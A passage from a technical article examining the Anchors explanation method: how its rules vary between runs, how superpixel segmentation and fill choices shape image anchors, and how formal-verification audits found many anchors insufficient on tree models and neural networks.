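| IMDB reviews | DistilBERT | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Tweets (hate speech) | decision tree | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Tweets (hate speech) | random forest | 0.49 | 0.97 |

RoBERTa and DistilBERT are neural language models that read whole sentences. Repeated runs of Anchors agreed less often than repeated runs of LIME in five of the six cases, so the problem goes beyond word-count classifiers. The problem varies between texts. In the earlier experiment with the 10-layer network on restaurant reviews, the anchor matched the predicted words to the same degree in all ten runs for about half the reviews.

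Tabular data can have the same problem. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) reports that on Compas, a dataset of criminal defendants, Anchors gave an average of seven different rules when run repeatedly on the same record. This average is only a rough indication, because the paper also reports a standard deviation of 70. That is impossible if each record had about 50 runs, as in the rest of the experiment.

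The one perfect score in the table is misleading. For DistilBERT on film reviews, masking the anchor's words lowered the model's confidence by only 0.003 on average. FRED, the same paper's own method, looks for the words whose removal lowers confidence most. It selected 39% of the text on average, and masking all of that lowered confidence by just 0.020. When masking has so little effect, almost any word would be an anchor. The anchor search took 0.6 seconds, against 56 for RoBERTa, so it probably accepted one of the first rules it tried, and the same one each time.

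If the rule changes between runs, the review has several anchors, but it may have several even if the rule stays the same. In either case, the rule is evidence that its words were enough to keep the label in about 95% of masked copies, but not that the model relied on them more than on the review's other words. For a confident prediction, the precision of the empty rule is often more informative than the words in the anchor, because a value near 0.95 means that almost any other words would also have kept the label.

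## A beagle explained by image segments

Even when a review has many equally good anchors, a reader can look for the words of the reported anchor in other reviews, but this isn't possible with an anchor for a photograph. The image example in the 2018 paper explains why Inception-V3, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, labelled a picture of a dog "beagle".

A rule made of single pixels would be long and unreadable, so Ribeiro and colleagues first cut the photograph into superpixels with quick shift, an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour. To test a rule, the method keeps the superpixels in the rule, covers the rest with another picture, and checks whether the network still predicts "beagle".

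The rule consists of patches that show parts of the dog. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the network uses those parts to determine the breed. A patch of floor or wall in the rule would have suggested that the network relies on the background.

### Beagles underwater

Ribeiro and colleagues also show some "admittedly bizarre" altered images that the network still classified as a beagle with a probability above 90%. A person would expect a beagle to have legs and not to be underwater, in the sky or attached to a human body. These things turned out to matter less for the network's prediction, which they present as an insight into how the network works. In the same passage, they concede that the perturbation distribution is quite unrealistic.

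The insight is modest because the network must divide its probability among 1,000 classes, none of which is "collage", so "beagle" may be the best label available. A person choosing from the same list might pick it too. Legs are not essential for recognizing a dog in ordinary photographs either, since many show only the head.

The lack of realism matters more for the rule's precision, which is as poor a guide to real photographs as precision on masked text is to real reviews. But collages separate the dog from its surroundings, an advantage over realistic copies that Wäldchen and colleagues illustrated with a boat that always appears on water. The beagle example is therefore fair evidence that the network did not need the room to recognise this dog.

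### A rule that fits only one photograph

The 2018 paper uses the same photograph for a system that answers questions about pictures. The features are the words of the question, and the anchor for one answer is the word "What". The system answers "dog" to many questions that begin with "What", even when they are about the floor. A person can apply this rule to new questions.

The user study tested rules of this kind on two images. Students who saw one anchor predicted the system's answers with a precision of 93.0% on the first image and 98.9% on the second, compared with 57.5% and 76.3% for students who saw one LIME explanation. The students who saw an anchor made predictions for about three questions in ten. The study did not include rules made of superpixels, so its results are not evidence for image anchors.

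It is hard to see how students could have applied such a rule, because even a picture of the same dog taken a second later has different pixels, and the algorithm would divide it into different segments. Precision also does not test whether the network recognises beagles by, say, their ears and muzzle, though a reader will probably conclude that it does. Ribeiro and colleagues write that their image alterations "cannot be used for comparison of explanations across images". Rules over named concepts, such as "floppy ears", could apply to other photographs.

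Coverage loses its meaning as well. In Alibi, a setting called *p_sample* determines what fraction of the superpixels the method covers, as Seldon's *Anchor explanations for ImageNet* explains. If the method covers each superpixel independently with probability $p$, a rule with $k$ superpixels has a coverage of

$$\mathrm{cov}(A)=(1-p)^k$$

A rule of four superpixels has a coverage of 0.06 at $p=0.5$ and 0.41 at $p=0.2$. Coverage here depends only on the rule's length and $p$, so a value of 0.41 does not mean that the rule explains 41% of beagle photographs, or of any photographs.

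### Where the cuts fall

The rule also depends on how the algorithm divides the picture. Suppose a dog's head fills 12% of a photograph, and a network predicts "beagle" whenever at least three quarters of the head is visible. The algorithm covers each segment with probability 1/2.

| How the algorithm cuts the head | Segments in the shortest rule | Coverage | Equally good rules |
|---|---|---|---|
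| one segment, together with part of the sofa | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 equal segments | 3 | 1/8 | 4 |
| 12 equal segments | 9 | 1/512 | 220 |

With 12 segments, a rule of eight segments has a precision of 0.9375, just below the threshold, so the rule needs a ninth segment. The network and the photograph are the same in all three rows. In the first row, the user sees part of the sofa highlighted, although the network does not use the sofa. In the last row, the rule is long, and the method has to choose among 220 equally good rules.

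Keak's bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Visual Explainability Methods for Image Classification* (2026), shows the same trade-off in LIME explanations of a golden retriever photograph. With 30 segments, some covered both the dog and the road behind it, and LIME highlighted the road too. With 100, the ears, eyes and mouth were in separate segments. With 200, the segments were so small that Keak found it hard to relate the top five to a golden retriever.

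On medical images, poor segmentation can hide the finding. *Tumors*, a page from a Carleton College student project that applied Anchors to brain scans, shows an anchor that covers a fairly large area, with the tumour as a small white ellipse at its left edge. The tumour had no superpixel of its own, so the anchor could not include it without the tissue around it. The project also ran Anchors on animal photographs, and when an anchor included background, the students could not always tell whether the search or the segmentation was responsible.

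Seldon recommends tuning the segmentation and lets users choose among three standard algorithms or supply their own. Its example divides a photograph of a Persian cat into about 15 segments. Tuning helps if the user knows where the relevant object is, but a user who adjusts the segments until the explanation looks sensible may hide evidence of a fault. Tuning is also harder for pictures that do not consist of objects on a background. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) therefore studies segmentation as a separate choice when LIME explains classifiers of scanned pages.

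Some evidence suggests that the choice of segmentation algorithm matters less than the size of the segments. *From Pixels to Perception* (2025) describes a classifier that selects a few superpixels and predicts from them. Its accuracy on a set of ImageNet photographs was 94.42% with SLIC, which clusters pixels by colour and position, and 93.95% with the Watershed algorithm. SLIC's settings made little difference as long as there were more than about 20 segments. But this experiment measured accuracy, and two segmentations can support equally accurate predictions while highlighting different patches.

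### What covers the rest of the picture

Alibi can fill a covered superpixel with its average colour or with part of another picture, while related methods often use a single plain colour. An invented network shows how much this choice matters. It divides a photograph into six segments and gives "beagle" 4 points for the ears, 3 for the muzzle, 2 for the body and none for the three background segments. It predicts "beagle" if this total exceeds the highest score among the other labels, which starts at 1.

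| Fill | Effect of covering a segment | Precision with no conditions | Shortest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain grey | its points disappear | 0.875 | any one part of the dog |
| the segment's average colour | half of its points remain | 1 | no conditions |
| a photograph of a cat | its points disappear and "cat" gains 1 | 0.5 | ears and muzzle, or ears and body |

Filling a segment with its average colour leaves a brown patch where the dog's body was, which can still help a network that uses coat colour. Smaller segments preserve more of the image, because their average colours together form a coarse copy of the photograph. If every segment were a single pixel, this fill would change nothing, and every image would get the empty anchor. Filling with the cat photograph instead adds evidence for another label, so the rule has to keep more of the dog.

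Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, distinguish three ways to fill the hidden part of an image: with values drawn independently of the visible part, with values drawn to match it, or with a fixed value. Independent values can produce combinations that never occur in real images, while matched values stay realistic. Alkhatib and Lowry chose the fixed value because it is simple and works with many explanation methods. Their method selects a region that keeps the prediction with a probability the user sets. They describe this guarantee as holding "regardless of the information carried by the excluded features", but it covers only the fixed value that replaces those features.

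*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves that a region is a formally sufficient set exactly when the prediction stays the same however the rest of the image is filled. Showing that a region meets this condition for an image network requires formal verification.

### Black pictures and nearly whole ones

An empty image anchor, which Alibi shows as a black picture, can have several causes. Whichever parts of the image remained may have been enough for the network to predict "beagle", as with a close-up of a dog that fills the frame. The fill that replaces the hidden segments may also have left too much of the original, as average colours can, or a picture used as the fill may itself show a beagle. A user can test these explanations by repeating the search with a different fill.

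An anchor that includes nearly every segment may mean that the input is close to the decision boundary, as for the man in the census data. The cover may also contain strong evidence for another class, or the evidence for the predicted class may be spread across the picture, as it might be for a landscape. With 15 segments, a rule that fixes all of them has a coverage of 1 in 32,768. Alibi estimates coverage from 10,000 samples by default, so it will usually report zero for such a rule.

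Changing the precision threshold makes the region larger or smaller, but students at Carleton College found that the best threshold differed from one animal photograph to the next. They considered this a major limitation, since users cannot reasonably adjust the threshold for every image. This variation also makes region size a poor basis for comparing two images.

### Overinterpretation

Superpixels are readable partly because the algorithm produces connected patches, often with edges that follow those of objects, whether or not the network uses them as a person would. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for sufficient sets of single pixels instead. They masked pixels one at a time with the average value over all images, always choosing the pixel whose masking reduced the network's confidence least. The explanation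 is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the confidence above a threshold when all the others are masked.

A set can pass this test and fail the one for an anchor, or the reverse. This test requires a confidence of, say, 0.99 on a single altered image. For an anchor, the label must stay the same on 95% of many altered images, most of which still show parts of the picture outside the rule.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the networks were at least 99% confident when given, on average, less than 5% of the pixels (about 50 out of 1,024). For ImageNet photographs, Inception v3, the same type of network as in the beagle example, needed about 9% of the pixels for 90% confidence. The search for these larger images used a faster method that masks pixels in batches. The pixels it found often lay along the borders of the image, outside the object. They traced the plate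 and table around a pizza, and included bamboo for a panda and sky for a traffic light. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that the network finds strong evidence for a class where a person sees nothing relevant.

Four people classified 100 CIFAR-10 images with most pixels masked. With 5% of pixels visible, they were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for complete images. Four people is a small sample, but the drop from complete images is very large.

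To check whether these pixels carry real information, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on them alone. One type of network reached 92.49% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, almost the same as its 92.52% on complete images. With a random 5% of the pixels, it reached 50.25%. They conclude that the small sets reflect genuine statistical patterns in the dataset. The first comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original network used the complete image to select the pixels, and their positions may reveal its prediction to the new network. Randomly chosen pixels cannot reveal the prediction in this way, and 50% accuracy is still five times what guessing would give.

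The pixel sets also varied between networks and between search methods. One network classified its own 5% sets with 94.8% accuracy, but a separately trained network of the same design reached only 25.8% on them. Two search algorithms selected different pixels on CIFAR-10, and one tended to select pixels near the edges of the images. Each set is one of many that would have been enough for the prediction, as with the text anchors for confidently classified reviews.

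Images that the networks misclassified had smaller sufficient sets than images they classified correctly, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images. Combining several networks made the sets larger and improved accuracy. A short anchor may therefore not be a sign of clear reasoning, at least in pixel-level explanations.

The beagle rule could not have revealed overinterpretation within the dog. If the network relied on a few scattered pixels along the dog's outline, a search over superpixels would still return recognisable patches of dog that contained those pixels. Carter and colleagues warn that methods biased toward what people expect may lead users to think a model works as intended.

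*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) reports more favourable results. It uses ReX, a tool that divides an image into four parts, covers them in every combination, and repeats this with finer parts and different random divisions. ReX then builds a small sufficient set from the most influential pixels. These sets almost always lie inside, or overlap, a person's outline of the object. This does not refute Carter and colleagues, because overlap is a weak requirement and the network only has to give the same label, sometimes with very low confidence. The paper also acknowledges that virtually every altered image is unlike the network's training data.

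### What people recognise in the fragments

Larger fragments are easier to read than scattered pixels. In *Minimalistic Explanations*, Schuessler and Weiß (2019) ran a pilot study with 20 researchers, 15 of whom returned the questionnaire. Participants saw fragments of photographs of seven everyday objects and were asked to name each object. The study calls these fragments anchors, but LIME or a person selected them, not the Anchors search. Participants named the object correctly in 75.64% of cases when the fragment explained a correct label, and in 18.52% when it explained a wrong one.

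Participants trusted fragments chosen by people more than those chosen by LIME, rating them 3.83 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.99. That is about 28% higher, though the abstract gives the difference as 79%. The 79% figure matches the gap between the ratings of fragments for correct labels (3.89) and wrong ones (2.17).

The pilot did not test whether people could predict what the network would do with another photograph, which is harder than naming the object in a fragment. It did show a limit of any rule made of segments. When people marked the regions behind their own decisions, they often circled several that mattered because of how they were arranged. One person mistook a bottle opener for a key because of its overall shape. An anchor can require that an ear and a muzzle be present, but it cannot specify that the ear is above the muzzle.

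### Medical images

The Carleton students found Anchors quite effective on brain scans when the network's prediction was correct. In one example, the method located the tumour in under five seconds, roughly a hundred times faster than a typical search on their animal photographs. When the network predicted a tumour in a healthy brain, or confused two types of tumour, they found the anchors of little use. Their page gives no accuracy or overlap figures, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how well it works overall. An anchor for a wrong prediction could still help a developer find the cause of the error, but it wouldn't help a doctor locate a tumour.

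*Med-CAM* (2026) tests a related method on sets of medical images, searching for the smallest region of each image that preserves a classifier's output. On microscope images of breast tissue, the classifier's average confidence rose from 85% on the complete image to 96% on the selected region. On retinal photographs, it rose from 75% to 93%. The paper treats the increase as a sign that the method isolates the diagnostic evidence, and the regions selected in tissue images do include gland boundaries and clusters of malignant cells.

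Carter and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a similar result. Their networks were 1 to 4 percentage points more confident on 5% of the pixels than on the complete image, which they took as a sign of severe overinterpretation. The retina classifier is right on 79% of test images, so an average confidence of 93% on fragments suggests that removing the rest of the image made it overconfident. Confidence alone isn't enough to tell which reading is correct, so doctors would have to judge whether the fragments are enough for a diagnosis.

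*Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) compared other explanation methods with doctors' markings of abnormalities on 921 chest X-rays. It applied LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map from a network's internal activity, to an Inception-V3 model. The three methods often missed the marked regions and agreed little with one another. Some of the mismatch may come from the classifier, whose average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.74. If the network did not use the abnormality, an explanation that points away from it is accurate.

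A stricter kind of region would partly answer the objection that sufficiency is too easy to satisfy. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses ReX to find "complete" explanations. The pixels must be enough to produce the label when a plain value covers everything else, and removing them from the original image must change the label. These regions are generally larger than merely sufficient ones. In the beagle example, the removal test would show whether the network still predicts "beagle" from the photograph without the patches in the rule.

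## Anchors tested by formal verification

Anchors estimates a rule's precision from altered copies of the input. The estimate depends on how the method makes the copies, and a sample of a few thousand can miss a rare failure. For some models, a program can test the rule more strictly by reasoning about every input that satisfies it, and either find one with a different prediction or prove that none exists.

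### What the solver checks

Let $v$ be the input, $f(v)$ its prediction and $\mathbb{F}$ the set of all possible inputs, meaning every combination of feature values. A set $S$ of features is formally sufficient if

$$\forall x\in\mathbb{F}:\quad\Big(\bigwedge_{i\in S}x_i=v_i\Big)\;\rightarrow\;f(x)=f(v)$$

In words, every input that has the same values as $v$ for the features in $S$ gets the same prediction. The definition has no precision threshold and no perturbation distribution. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) also requires that removing any one feature from the set would break the guarantee. Without this requirement, the full anchor, which contains every feature, would always qualify.

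Researchers test a rule with a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution. The constraints require an input that satisfies the rule but for which the model makes a different prediction. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the rule holds for all inputs. The solver doesn't have to try inputs one by one, because a single deduction can eliminate millions of them.

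The model must also be written as a set of constraints, so this test needs access to the model's internals, which Anchors does not. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, encoded boosted trees this way. Each path through a tree becomes an if-then constraint: if the input meets the conditions along the path, the tree adds the points at the path's end. Other constraints add up the points for each class, and the condition that the model predicts a different class becomes an inequality between two totals.

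### The pit viper and the toad

The example is a tiny model that sorts animals into seven classes. Each class has one tree, which checks one feature, and the model predicts the class with the most points.

| Class | Feature checked | Points if yes | Points if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| amphibian | tail | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| bird | feathers | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| bug | six legs | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
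| fish | fins | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| invertebrate | backbone | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| mammal | gives milk | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| reptile | venomous | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

A pit viper is venomous, so "reptile" scores 0.0290 and every other class gets a negative score. Anchors returned the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins" for this prediction. A toad meets all four conditions, but it has no tail and, in this dataset, is not venomous, so "amphibian" scores highest at 0.0079, while "reptile" scores −0.0445.

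The toad is a real animal from the dataset, not an impossible combination of features. Birds are exceptions too. They have no hair, milk, teeth or fins, and feathers add 0.2853 points, so the model labels any bird that meets the rule's conditions a bird. Unless the altered copies almost never had feathers, the rule fails far more often than the 5% of cases an anchor is allowed to miss. Two of its conditions, hair and teeth, concern features the model never uses.

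The solver can also build a rule that holds without exception. It starts with all the features and removes them one at a time, restoring a feature if its removal allows a counterexample. For the pit viper, this leaves six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. These keep every rival class at −0.0537 or lower, which is less than "reptile" gets even without venom. "Venomous" could replace "tail", because 0.0290 is more than "amphibian" can ever get, so two six-condition rules have the same guarantee. The order in which the procedure tries the features determines which rule it returns.

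A guaranteed rule can also be very short. For a bear, "gives milk" is enough, because it gives the mammal class a score of 0.3615, which is higher than any other class can reach.

### The audit of boosted trees

Ignatiev and colleagues then tested Anchors on the three tabular datasets from the 2018 paper and two others, one on criminal defendants and one on German credit applicants. For each dataset they trained boosted trees (50 per class, each of depth three), ran Anchors on every distinct record, and checked each rule with the solver. They sorted the rules into three groups, which Marques-Silva calls incorrect (the solver found a counterexample), redundant (the rule holds but has at least one unnecessary condition) and correct (the rule holds and needs every condition).

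| Dataset | Features | Incorrect | Redundant | Correct | Average conditions, Anchors | Average conditions, smallest guaranteed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 12 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Loans | 9 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Released prisoners | 15 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Criminal defendants | 11 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| German credit | 21 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.2 | 6.3 |

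The last two columns explain most of the pattern. A rule with fewer conditions than the smallest guaranteed rule must have a counterexample, so Anchors fails most often where its rules are shortest relative to that minimum. The loan model is the exception because its predictions depend mostly on the credit score, and one condition is often enough to guarantee the prediction.

LIME's features were incorrect less often than the anchors on four of the five datasets, at rates of 61.3% on the census data and 85.3% on the German credit data. However, the setup favoured LIME. Users have to tell LIME how many features to list, and the researchers used the size of a guaranteed rule for the same record. Anchors had to choose its own rule length and usually stopped sooner.

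Checking one rule took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average. Repairing an incorrect rule took longer, up to 8 seconds on the German credit data, and finding the smallest guaranteed rule there took about a minute. The repair procedure tries to drop features outside the anchor first, to keep as much of the anchor as it can. For the pit viper, it kept "no milk" and "no fins" and replaced the other two conditions.

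### How often an incorrect rule fails

This audit counts a rule as incorrect if it has even one counterexample, so the 99.4% figure for the prisoner data is the share of rules with at least one exception. It doesn't show how many exceptions each rule has. Suppose a rule fixes three of twelve features and the other nine can each take four values, which leaves 262,144 possible inputs. If all of them are equally likely, the audit would count as incorrect both a rule with 95% precision, which may fail on about 13,100 inputs, and a rule with 99.9996% precision, which fails on only one.

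To measure how often a rule fails, a program has to count the counterexamples instead of stopping at the first. Narodytska and co-authors did this in 2019 with model counting, which computes or approximates the number of solutions to a set of constraints. Marques-Silva reports that, for the rules they tested, they found a significant likelihood that an input satisfying the rule would get a different prediction from the one the rule was meant to explain.

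Computing a rule's exact precision by counting is hard for models in general, but easy for a single decision tree, because its leaves cover separate blocks of inputs. If the features are independent and all their values are equally likely, the probability of reaching a leaf is the share of values it allows for each feature, multiplied together. For example, a leaf that allows one of two values for sex and two of four values for region has a probability of 1/2 × 2/4 = 1/4. With the features in the rule fixed, the probabilities of the leaves with the original label add up to the rule's exact precision.

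In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), Izza, Huang and colleagues used such exact probabilities to find short rules. They start with the features on the input's path through the tree. Fixing all of these features guarantees the prediction, because every input that shares their values ends in the same leaf. They then drop features one at a time as long as the exact precision stays above a threshold $\delta$. The result, called a probabilistic abductive explanation, is the same kind of object as the $\delta$-relevant sets that Wäldchen and colleagues studied and as an anchor tested on uniformly random inputs.

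This procedure can stop too early because removing a condition sometimes raises a rule's precision. Removing two conditions together might then be acceptable even if removing either one alone is not. This rarely mattered in the experiments, where at least 96% of the rules for every dataset and threshold had no unnecessary conditions.

Izza and colleagues compared these rules with anchors on up to 500 inputs from each of seven datasets. They ran Anchors with its usual threshold of 0.95 and measured precision assuming that all inputs are equally likely. This assumption could be unfair to Anchors, which draws its altered copies from real data, so they also ran it with uniformly random data. The table shows the results of this second test, which is more favourable to Anchors.

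| Dataset | Average path length in the tree | Conditions, Anchors | Precision, Anchors | Anchor features off the path | Conditions, exact method | Precision, exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 10.7 | 10.0 | 93.7% | 29% | 6.3 | 98.6% |
| Skin diseases | 5.1 | 13.1 | 87.2% | 43% | 4.1 | 99.7% |
| Chess endgames | 6.6 | 3.6 | 97.3% | 17% | 4.0 | 98.1% |
| Letters | 11.8 | 13.7 | 66.3% | 47% | 8.0 | 99.5% |
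| Soybean diseases | 7.3 | 19.2 | 75.0% | 66% | 6.4 | 99.8% |
| Spam | 8.5 | 28.0 | 65.3% | 86% | 3.8 | 96.5% |
| Texture | 6.6 | 17.5 | 31.6% | 84% | 5.4 | 99.4% |

Only the chess anchors reached 95% precision on average. When Anchors used the training data instead, its precision ranged from 32% to 77%. On five of the seven datasets, the average anchor in the table was longer than the path, although the path alone guarantees the prediction. One anchor for the spam data had 57 conditions, while the longest path had 14. Each spam anchor took 835 seconds to compute on average, while the exact method took about a hundredth of a second.

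Including a feature off the path is not always a mistake. If a rule leaves a feature on the path free, some altered inputs take other branches, and fixing a feature tested on those branches may keep the label the same. But this would have to raise precision, and the texture anchors, with 84% of their features off the path, had a precision of 31.6%. Izza and colleagues attribute the poor results to the limits of methods that don't use the model's internal structure. Wide bins for numerical features may also have contributed, as they did on the census data.

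The exact method also shows how much shorter rules become when a small error is allowed. Lowering the threshold from certainty to 0.95 shortened the average rule from 7.5 conditions to 3.8 for spam, but only from 8.2 to 8.0 for letters. With naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent pieces of evidence, the same change shortened rules for a mushroom dataset from 10.3 conditions to 4.8. The drop was larger for the majority vote with 101 features, from 51 conditions to 16.

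### The audit of neural networks

The most recent of these audits covers image classifiers. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) tested the feature sets that Anchors selected for 100 images from each of three collections. They also tested SIS, the pixel-masking search by Carter and colleagues. Checking all possible images would take too much computation, so they required only that the prediction stay the same when the features outside the set change by any amount within a fixed distance of the original image.

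| Images | Anchors: sufficient sets | SIS: sufficient sets | Anchors: seconds per image | Guaranteed method: seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 25% | 22% | 0.56 | 122 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3% | 0% | 1.17 | 1,181 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 17% | 6% | 0.14 | 10,235 |

Unlike the toad's failures, these involve counterexamples that stay close to the original, rather than collages or animals that nobody has seen. But they are worst cases. Neural networks are known to change their predictions under tiny, coordinated changes to many pixels that random noise would almost never produce. Anchors tests a set by random sampling, so it can correctly report high precision for a set that a verifier correctly rejects. The study doesn't measure how often a random change within the same distance would change the label, which is the figure needed to judge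 Anchors by its own standard.

### What an anchor promises

Defenders of Anchors can answer that these audits, except the one on decision trees, judge the method by a standard it was not designed to meet. Ribeiro and colleagues define an anchor by a precision of at least 0.95 under a particular distribution of altered copies of the input. In the 101-feature vote, every 16-condition anchor meets this definition but would fail a solver's test. That failure does not make the anchors incorrect, because the definition allows some altered copies to receive a different prediction.

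The second part of the reply is that the solver searches through inputs that can't exist. It may refute a rule about husbands with a counterexample listed as a husband who is female and has never married. A bank has no reason to care what its model would predict for such a person.

Marques-Silva's criticism is based on the 2018 paper's statement that changes to the other feature values "do not matter" once the rule holds. Taken literally, this describes a formally sufficient set, and an anchor with a counterexample is not one. The paper's mathematical definition is weaker, so the criticism applies to the statement, not the method. But a user who sees an if-then rule will probably read it the way Marques-Silva does, especially if the precision isn't displayed beside it.

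Izza and colleagues object on practical grounds that conditions compatible with both an approved and a declined loan offer no insight into why the bank declined an application. That goes too far when 95 of every 100 applicants who meet the conditions get the same answer, but the objection has force if the true figure is 60, as it often was on decision trees. Those results can't be excused on the grounds that an anchor is only meant to hold with high probability, because Izza and colleagues measured that probability, gave Anchors data from the same uniform distribution, and still found averages below the threshold on six of seven datasets.

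The altered copies that Anchors uses to estimate a rule's precision on tables also include impossible people. If such people should not count as counterexamples to a rule, they should be left out of its precision estimate too.

### Excluding impossible inputs

Researchers can test how many of the counterexamples are impossible. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extracted rules about the features from the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the person is married". They kept only rules that had no exceptions in that data and added them to the solver's constraints, so every counterexample had to satisfy them all.

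They repeated the audit on 62 versions of 24 datasets. The versions differed in how numerical features were divided into intervals. The models were decision lists (a chain of "if … else if …" rules), boosted trees, and binarised neural networks, whose weights take only two values.

| Method | Model | Correct, all inputs allowed | Correct, impossible inputs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | decision lists | 24.0% | 73.9% |
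| | boosted trees | 13.9% | 73.0% |
| | neural networks | 6.6% | 70.1% |
| LIME | decision lists | 6.1% | 31.1% |
| | boosted trees | 38.3% | 60.6% |
| | neural networks | 8.2% | 47.9% |
| SHAP | decision lists | 49.5% | 91.7% |
| | boosted trees | 72.9% | 93.8% |
| | neural networks | 58.9% | 95.0% |

"Correct" here includes rules with more conditions than they need. The change for Anchors is very large. Most of the rules that failed the first test did so only because of inputs that break some regularity in the data, which supports the reply. More than a quarter still failed, although a rule with a precision of 95% is allowed some exceptions. SHAP's high figures are due in large part to the length of its explanations. Yu and colleagues counted every feature whose weight supported the prediction, and a longer list is more likely to be sufficient.

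The extracted rules may not hold beyond the data they come from. Yu and colleagues illustrate their method with a table of six people, in which the only man with the relationship "not in family" is separated. The table therefore yields the rule that every such man is separated, and the method uses this rule to drop the condition "separated" from the explanation of his predicted income. In the real population, many men in that category have never married, so the shorter explanation would fail for them. The table is only an illustration, but real datasets also contain combinations of features with so few examples that a coincidence can look like a general rule.

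On the actual datasets, individual rules held for about 99% of records that the extraction had not used. But the method extracted roughly 2,000 rules per dataset. If each has exceptions in 1% of new records, the average new record breaks about 20 rules, though the exceptions are probably concentrated in a few unusual people. The figures of 70% to 74% for Anchors are therefore somewhat too generous, since some of the excluded inputs are real. They may also be too harsh in other cases, because the extracted rules won't catch every impossible combination. As a partial remedy, the software can list the rules an explanation depends on, so that a person can reject any implausible rule.

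Excluding impossible inputs can also shorten the guaranteed rules. Yu and colleagues prove that every formally sufficient set of features contains a subset that is sufficient once impossible inputs are excluded, so the shortest set never gets longer.

| Dataset | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 7.5 → 3.7 | 5.0 → 2.8 | 7.5 → 3.0 |
| Criminal defendants | 5.7 → 3.7 | 3.9 → 3.1 | 4.4 → 2.8 |
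| Loans | 5.3 → 4.3 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 4.4 → 2.5 |
| Released prisoners | 9.5 → 5.6 | 6.0 → 4.0 | 7.0 → 4.0 |

The table gives the average number of conditions in the shortest guaranteed rule, before and after. For some inputs in the wider collection the drop was much larger, from 17 conditions to 2 in one case. On the census data, the guaranteed rules for boosted trees became as short as the anchors in the 2019 audit, which averaged 2.8 conditions, although the two studies trained different models. Guaranteed rules are therefore long partly because they have to rule out people who don't exist. Like an anchor, a guaranteed rule gives little information about the inputs it doesn't cover.

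### Guaranteed rules for images

For models of this size, finding a guaranteed rule takes less time than running Anchors. Yu and colleagues found one in about 80 milliseconds for boosted trees and 200 milliseconds for neural networks, while Anchors took about 350 milliseconds for the trees and 11 seconds for the networks. This speed advantage does not hold for images.

To check whether a set of pixels is sufficient, Bassan and colleagues pass ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. In their worked example, a network with three inputs gives 15 points to class 1 and 46 to class 2. They then fix the second and third inputs and let the first take any value from 0 to 1. Computing the ranges layer by layer shows that class 1 can get 15 to 22 points and class 2 46 to 55. These ranges don't overlap, so the two fixed inputs are sufficient to guarantee the prediction of class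 2.

Each check takes a lot of computation for a large network, and finding a set from which no feature can be removed takes about one check per feature. The researchers therefore merge neurons that behave alike, which makes the network smaller but the score ranges wider. If the ranges still don't overlap, the set is also sufficient for the original network. If they do overlap, the result may be inconclusive. In the example, with all three hidden neurons merged and only the third input fixed, class 1 can score 4 to 28 points and class 2 can score 17 to 59, so the ranges overlap. Separating one of the neurons again narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which don't overlap, proving that the third input alone is sufficient.

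This cut computing time by 36% to 56%, depending on the images, but the sets remained large. The researchers stopped the search after a fixed time and recorded how many features were left.

| Images | Time limit | Features left, merged networks | Features left, original network only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 seconds | 204 | 409 |
| Small photographs | 1,000 seconds | 308 | 449 |
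| Traffic signs | 10,000 seconds | 231 | 502 |

A digit has 784 pixels, so even the better method had to fix about a quarter of the image on average. Some of these sets would have shrunk further with more time, and their sizes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 129 for the digits. The guarantee also covered only changes to the other pixels within a fixed distance. A guarantee over all possible images could never need fewer pixels and would probably need many more. On the same kind of small photographs, Carter and colleagues found that about 50 pixels were enough to make a network 99% confident when an average value replaced all the others. The guaranteed sets for these photographs are roughly six times as large, if each pixel counts as one feature.

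A rule that lists the brightness of 204 pixels is too long for anyone to understand, and it would apply to hardly any other image. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification tools still work poorly on state-of-the-art networks, so a guarantee for a network like the one that recognised the beagle is probably not possible yet.

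## Tabular data: what a 95% rule leaves unknown

A solver rejects a rule if it finds any exception, even an impossible one. But when a rule's exceptions are all real people and its reported precision is exactly right, the reader still knows only how common the exceptions are, not who they are.

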